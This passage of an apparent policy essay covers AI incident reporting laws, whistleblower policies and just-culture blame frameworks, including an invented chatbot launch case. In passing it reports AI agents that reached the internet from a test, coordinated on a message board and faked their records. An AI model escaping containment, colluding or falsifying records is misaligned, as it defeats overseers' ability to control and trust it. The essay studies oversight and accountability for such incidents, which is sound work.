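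In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The bill's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believed an earlier bill of his would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits.

### Confidential reports without immunity

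The American laws treat reports in nearly the opposite way to ASRS. Under ASRS, the FAA gives up the right to punish a pilot over a report, and NASA publishes its findings with the names removed. In California, the public cannot obtain a company's report through a records request, but the state can use it against the company. The California Legislature's text of SB 53 also lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies.

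This division is sensible in one respect, since a company that has caused a death should not gain immunity by filing a report. Aviation does not offer that either. Confidentiality also lowers D a little, because a plaintiff cannot get the report just by asking the state for it. But confidentiality denies other developers the kind of warning that TWA's pilots needed in 1974. A company could report a flaw in a common type of sandbox to the state, and its competitors might keep using the same design.

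California must at least publish an annual summary of the incidents its officials have reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first one. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that heard Snow's evidence, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The summary should help to answer that question, but a low number of incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, little met the definition, or companies kept quiet.

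New York's three-day deadline is much shorter, and its penalties for repeat violations are larger, at up to $3 million according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A team of specialists could raise p more than a higher fine would raise F, if it looks for incidents that companies have not reported. The short deadline also limits how long a company can spend polishing its account, though the first report will often be wrong about the cause.

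### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes that narrowed it. An engineer who maintains servers and reports an agent where it should not be could have no protection under this law, though other employment laws might help.

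OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, provides an anonymous reporting line and confirms that staff may go to government agencies without telling OpenAI first.

The policy treats misconduct and safety differently, though. A report of misconduct can lead to an investigation with interviews and a finding. A safety concern goes to the compliance team, which checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. That is reasonable for a disagreement about which risks are acceptable, which investigators cannot settle by establishing who did what. It is less suitable for a warning like the one employees reportedly gave executives,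 that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly. The executives already knew about the risk, so the compliance team could have ended the process by confirming that the right people had decided to go ahead.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, judged OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that it fully or partly addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations. But the policy omitted several SB 53 requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, and did not explain how staff could appeal. AIWI also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may be impossible to enforce in court, because most American technology workers' contracts let employers dismiss them at will. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches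 of its own safety commitments. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable.

AIWI cites research finding that more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most employees probably raise a problem with their employer before going anywhere else, so this figure does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous.

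The dismissals at OpenAI also show that these protections may not cover what staff tell outside investigators. The policy's "outside authorities" are government bodies, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people within the company. METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI, and under the policy, unauthorised disclosure to third parties counts as misconduct. If Tomek Korbak told METR more than OpenAI had authorised, as the company seems to believe, neither the policy nor SB 53 clearly protected him, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. A company that wants outsiders to investigate could fix this by stating in writing that its staff may answer any question the investigators ask.

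### Proposals for independent investigations

On 28 July, a month before it published its findings on the intrusion, METR suggested how outside investigations should work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the plan. Companies would log every incident in which an agent clearly acted against its developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a May report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

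Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fixes would remove it. Researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. They might also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests a shorter first inquiry to give the public the basic facts.

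OpenAI gave METR's team much of this in August, but not the ability to run the main model. The larger weakness is that the plan mostly covers root causes in how a company trained and deployed a model, so researchers could follow it fully without asking why managers had restarted a test. This focus is understandable, since METR's expertise is in AI systems.

The plan also depends on the company's consent. According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the intrusion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. This body would resemble the NTSB, and it would raise p in the inequality for every event it learned about. It would probably investigate a handful of serious cases a year, as crash investigators do, and would seldom hear about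 events that ended harmlessly.

### Near misses nobody has to report

Suppose an engineer notices that an agent under test has reached the internet for ten minutes. It touched no one else's computers, and a colleague closes the gap. This is much like what an OpenAI team saw in May. Under each of the current arrangements, the event could easily stay inside the company:

- European law would not require a report unless the event counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, because the agent harmed nobody.
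- California and New York would not require one, because nobody died or was injured, unless the company decided that the agent had deceived it in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe.
- SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer for telling the state, because ten minutes online is not obviously a "specific and substantial danger".
- OpenAI's policy would let the engineer raise a concern, but nothing in it would get the warning to other companies.
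- OpenAI's own disclosure rules might lead it to publish the event, if its staff flagged the case and its safety teams agreed.

Internal procedures do not guarantee that an incident will reach the right manager. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, that it had incident plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. Yet news of the agents' message board was slow to reach its security leaders the following summer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" after an investigation, so it does not require a postmortem even for a serious incident.

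Some researchers want the law to require reports of all incidents, including near misses. But officials could receive more reports than they can read, as Sidhu and colleagues note. A duty to report would also do little about events that only one person saw, for the same reason that penalties do little. Automatic monitoring will catch some of these events, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. AI agents can also fake their records, as OpenAI's did.

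The alternative is a voluntary channel modelled on ASRS. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. An organisation with no power to punish could receive reports from engineers at every company, remove the names and publish the lessons. NASA's experience with ASRS suggests that a small agency can handle many reports if it does not have to investigate each one. Protecting engineers would be harder than protecting pilots has been, because the FAA can waive its own penalties but cannot stop an employer from firing someone. A law would have to forbid companies from punishing people for reporting, and confidentiality agreements would have to permit the reports. Removing names would also work less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on the same routes, but a description of an unusual AI test might identify the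 company, and perhaps the few people who ran it.

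## Where individual responsibility should remain

Even the American and Danish aviation reporting schemes allow punishment for some conduct. An AI company that promises blameless reviews also has to decide what conduct it will punish, and whether its executives face the same rules as its engineers. Safety researchers have proposed several ways to decide, mostly with pilots and nurses in mind.

### Two tests for individual blame

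James Reason's Swiss cheese model did much to popularise systems-focused review, but he did not want an amnesty for everyone. As Reason argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), letting reckless people off would strike their colleagues as unjust. He drew up a decision tree for judging each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a close call. A manager works through these questions in order:

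- Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
- Had the person taken drugs or alcohol? Taking an unauthorised drug for a medical condition is less blameworthy than taking one for fun.
- Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear, workable and correct, the act may have been reckless. If not, the organisation is mostly at fault.
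- Would a colleague with similar training and experience probably have done the same? If so, the person is blameless. If not, the manager checks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience before considering negligence.
- Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This does not make the latest one more blameworthy, but the person may need retraining or a different job.

Reason credits Neil Johnston with the substitution test, the question of whether a similar colleague would have acted the same way. A technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would have failed it, because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. Reason still considered him largely blameless, since he had taught himself most of the work and nobody had supervised him adequately.

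James Reason estimated that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, though he gave no data. He supported severe penalties for the few people who deserve them, partly because a habitually reckless worker endangers colleagues. He also warned that delayed punishment generally causes resentment and fails to improve behaviour. This is a problem when AI systems cause harm, because an investigation can take months.

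In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx, an engineer turned lawyer, uses a simpler scheme that distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that seems justified at the time, such as a nurse skipping an identity check because she knows the patient. Reckless behaviour means choosing to put others in danger, as a drunk driver does, and Marx would punish only reckless behaviour. Under a hospital flowchart from UMMS (2020), partly based on Reason's, managers should console people after human error, coach them after at-risk behaviour, and look for a system failure in both cases.

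Marx (2001) also wants managers to judge the choice and not the outcome. *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for each medication error, including 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job. Under these rules, a drunk nurse whose error did no harm might only receive coaching, while a careful nurse whose patient died could be dismissed. An AI company would make the same mistake if it disciplined only the people whose launches made the news.

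The two tests can give different results when someone breaks a rule. In one of Marx's examples, a hospital worker takes a patient's blood and is supposed to label the tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoy the patient, so the worker turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she picks up someone else's tube by mistake. Under Reason's test, she may have been reckless, because she knowingly broke a workable rule. Marx says she was not reckless, because she did not realise she was taking a serious risk.

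Marx's answer, which is not to punish every deliberate breach, is better for candour. If the hospital punished them all, a worker who knowingly labelled tubes away from the bedside would have a reason to say that she had labelled them there and had no idea what went wrong. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved someone knowingly breaking company policy. Punishing every breach could therefore silence many of the people who know most about what happened.

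However, Marx accepts that local habits influence what people consider reckless. Everyone would condemn a surgeon who did not scrub before an operation, but hospitals tolerate doctors who skip hand-washing between patients' beds. In the same way, a company that routinely launched models over its testers' objections could come to see this as normal.

### Penalties for ignoring proven rules

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors who specialise in patient safety, thought hospitals had taken the no-blame approach too far. Their main example in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009) was hand-washing. Wachter wrote in *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30% to 70% of the time they should have. His own hospital would suspend him for leaving discharge notes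 unsigned but would do nothing if he did not clean his hands for five years.

Wachter and Pronovost recommend considering penalties, from a stern rebuke to suspension, when six conditions are met. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, lists them:

- The safety problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that the practice reduces harm.
- The hospital has taught staff about the practice and the evidence.
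- The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any side effects.
- Staff understand which behaviour they will have to answer for.
- The hospital checks compliance fairly and openly.

Pronovost accepted that avoiding blame had encouraged staff to disclose errors, according to Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009). But he and Wachter saw "no blame" as a tool, not a moral principle. They warned that if doctors did not discipline one another, regulators and legislators would step in with cruder methods.

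In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker told his interviewer, Wachter, that he would consider penalties only once he was completely convinced that the hospital had dealt with every reasonable system explanation. He feared that managers who could punish staff for not washing their hands would stop looking for causes such as heavy workloads. Wachter asked whether staff could then use trivial complaints, such as disliking the colour of the soap, as excuses.

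Wachter has the better argument, because every workplace has some system problems, so Dekker's standard would rule out nearly all penalties. But Dekker's concern is reasonable when the managers who want the penalties also decide whether they have made the rule easy to follow, so someone else should check that.

Few AI safety practices have strong enough evidence behind them to justify penalising someone for skipping them. Engineers have long experience of releasing updates in stages and testing backups, so a company could fairly penalise someone who kept skipping these steps after it had made them easy. Much less is known about which test results should stop a model's launch, so penalties for ignoring a launch rule would need another justification, such as the company's public promise to follow it.

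### Who decides, and what injured people need

Dekker has a more basic objection to tests like Reason's and Marx's. He argues that blame is a judgement people make afterwards, not a fact they discover. One of his examples is a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand and faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. Prosecutors saw a crime, but an investigator could also have seen poor checks on surgeons arriving from abroad, or a hospital that had given him medical students instead of junior doctors as assistants. Each description suggests a different remedy.

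Some descriptions are still better supported than others, since evidence can show that someone read a warning or falsified a record. Dekker is more convincing about power. In the interview, he cited Terry von Thaden's finding that doctors typically thought the results of just-culture procedures were fair, while nurses typically thought they were unfair. He recommends panels that include people from different levels of the hierarchy, so that an operating-theatre nurse would help judge a surgeon. An AI company could similarly include a tester on a panel judging an executive.

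Dekker's alternative to punishment is restorative practice. A checklist by Dekker (2024) begins with the questions of who is hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. Its goals include helping people cope with guilt and humiliation, returning the worker to their job and addressing the systemic causes. The worker might also meet the injured patient. Dekker recalled that parents whose baby had died in a forceps delivery asked how the hospital was looking after the obstetrician.

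Restorative practice includes injured people in the process, unlike a blameless postmortem or either Reason's or Marx's test. It would be harder to use after a large AI failure, because the company might have hurt thousands of people it could not identify. Restorative practice also aims to return people to work, which is humane for a nurse who made a slip, but an executive who goes back to approving launches could put more people at risk.

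There is little evidence that either approach prevents accidents. A 2022 study co-written by Dekker reported improvements in how hospitals included the people affected, how staff coped and how good the recommendations were, but these are not measures of harm. Gregory reports in *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* that the researcher Edwards urged hospital leaders to be cautious about ordinary just-culture programmes because nobody had proved that they work.

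### Many hands and convenient culprits

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, listing it first among four barriers to accountability. Many people also contribute to an AI model, from those who collect its training data to those who approve its launch, and each may do too little to deserve much blame.

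Suppose ten teams each change part of a model, and each accepts a 1% chance that its change will cause serious harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one change causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Whoever approved the launch accepted that larger risk, which none of the teams had agreed to, even if they never added up the risks. OpenAI's sycophantic update went wrong in a similar way, since each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. A company can deal with this by making one senior person responsible for the total risk of a launch.

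Wachter describes Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader who would ask a nurse after a bad error whether they had done it on purpose. If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson replied that the fault was her own, because she was responsible for creating safe systems. This is admirable, but accepting fault is easy for a leader unless they also have to fix the system and face consequences if they don't.

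When responsibility is spread widely, people may be tempted to blame whoever is most visible, often a junior employee or a user, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests. Dobbe describes a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. In its first statement, Tesla stressed the driver's duty to stay engaged. The NTSB acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

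People can also blame the algorithm. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by the families of patients who died. The families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, despite knowing that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. That defence shifts responsibility from the algorithm to the reviewers, but leaves out whoever chose the tool and told staff how to use it.

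Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible for anything. But they argue that when people blame one, investigators should treat this as information about what failed. They divide the complaints into three types:

| Type of blame | Typical complaint | What it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The company did not explain the system well enough |
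| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The company gave the system too much authority over people |
| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | The system's design, training or use broke a shared moral or safety standard |

Killoran and Park's method of sorting complaints could help an investigator decide where to start. If fifty nurses complain that they could not override a system, the investigator should find out who removed the override. But the article is an opinion piece and does not test how often complaints point to the right cause. A company could also sort thousands of complaints this way without ever telling the complainants who approved the system. Killoran and Park intend their method to complement the law, and they note that courts ask who made which decisions.

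### An invented launch

Reason's test gives different results for people in different roles. Suppose a company's chatbot answers parents' questions about medicines. A tester finds that a new version recommends an adult dose for a child in 3 out of 40 long conversations, and she records this in the release file. Company rules require a safety panel, which can meet within two days, to review any fault that could injure someone. An executive reads the warning but approves the launch without the panel's review because the company has promised a business partner the new version by the next morning. An engineer sees the approval and releases the update. A child then takes an overdose and needs hospital treatment.

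| Question | Engineer | Tester | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they intend the harm? | No | No | No |
| Did they knowingly break a safety rule? | No, because the release system showed an approval | No, because she reported the fault | Yes, by skipping the panel |
| Was the rule workable? | Does not arise | Does not arise | Yes, because the panel could have met within two days |
| Would a similar colleague have done the same? | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Not needed, because the rule was workable |
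| Result | Blameless | No unsafe act | Possibly reckless |

Different facts would change these conclusions. If the engineer had read the warning and known that the panel had not met, he would have broken the rule too, although pressure from the executive would count in his favour. If the tester had recorded the fault as minor to avoid delaying the launch, she would share some responsibility. If the panel could not have met for a month, the rule was hardly workable, and the company would bear more of the blame.

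If company rules allow executives to skip the panel, the executive has not broken any rule, so blame under Reason's test depends on whether a similar colleague would have done the same. If other executives regularly skip the panel to meet deadlines, the executive is blameless. The test works badly for people who write procedures because Reason designed it for people who follow them. A company could make its executives almost impossible to blame by letting them override everything.

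Marx's definition of recklessness works better here because it does not require a broken rule. The executive knew that the chatbot had given a dangerous answer in 7.5% of the long test conversations and launched it anyway to save two days. A panel would probably call that reckless, unless the executive had misunderstood the warning.

The executive may reply that the launch was meant to benefit the company. The *Decision-making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, separates reckless rule-breaking for personal gain from rule-breaking in the "(imagined) interests of the organisation". The distinction may affect the penalty, but it matters little to the child. The panel should also look at whoever promised the date. *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, recommends actions for the person's manager as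 well as for the person. Here, that manager might be the chief executive.

None of these answers affects what the company owes the family. Marx says companies should keep compensation separate from discipline, so the family could have a good claim even if everyone involved were blameless.

### Five possible limits

Almost everyone agrees that a company should punish deliberate harm, and doing so is unlikely to make reports much less candid, because saboteurs do not volunteer them. But intent can be hard to recognise. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a widely used compression program. Whoever planted it had spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteers who maintained the program. A review that assumed everyone meant well would have missed the main cause. But a company could also falsely accuse an inconvenient employee of sabotage. It should therefore investigate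 suspected deliberate harm separately, and someone other than the employee's manager should decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

Concealment deserves a penalty even when the original error does not. In another of Marx's examples, a hospital technologist disliked her supervisor, so she forged a colleague's initials instead of asking the supervisor to double-check a unit of blood. No patient was harmed, but forged records could hide the next mistake.

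An employee who panics and says nothing for a day may then stay silent for good, to avoid being punished for the delay. A short grace period, like the 72 hours in Denmark's law, would reduce this problem. People may also avoid creating records. Dekker reports that after prosecutors in New Zealand obtained a cockpit recording from a fatal crash, pilots there began disabling their recorders. Penalties should therefore cover lying and disabling or destroying records, but not failing to mention every doubt. Staff who deal with regulators need a stricter rule, because Cruise's employees withheld a central fact largely by waiting for someone to ask about it.

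A ban on retaliation protects candour directly, because employees watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. The main risk is misuse. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could raise a safety concern first, and managers might then be afraid to discipline them. Dekker said in his interview that he had seen nurses threaten to report doctors to get their way. Someone independent of the manager could review any dismissal that follows a safety concern, and the company could give the employee its reasons in writing. Such a review might have shown whether OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers was retaliation.

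Punishing people who ignore a known serious risk could do more damage to candour. An executive who might lose their job for overriding a written warning has a good reason to avoid receiving one, and may hint that testers should phone instead. Testers might also protect themselves by sending hundreds of warnings, which would make the important ones hard to find. After an accident, the right warning would look obvious even if it had been one of fifty.

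These are serious objections, but without this limit the executive in the example would face no consequences for the most important decision. A company could reduce the damage by requiring executives to answer each serious warning in writing before a launch. A panel could then judge the reasons they gave at the time, including for some launches that went well, so that its judgment didn't depend on luck. It should treat deliberately avoiding information about a danger as seriously as ignoring a warning. Some executives would still find ways to avoid bad news, but that is probably worth accepting when a launch could seriously injure people outside the company, who had no say in the decision.

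The last possible limit concerns an executive who promises a fix after a failure and does not deliver it. If missing the deadline brings a penalty, executives may promise only easy fixes, such as another training course, or finish a fix they have discovered will not work. Dekker adds that it is unfair to hold people accountable for results they lack the authority to achieve. The executive therefore needs enough money and staff to do the work, and should be free to change the plan before the deadline if they explain why. Someone else should judge whether the promised fix is strong enough.

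An executive who misses the deadline without a good reason could lose the power to approve launches until the fix is finished, instead of being dismissed. This penalty would take effect immediately, avoiding the problem Reason saw with delayed punishment, and would stop the executive from launching another product while the fault remained.
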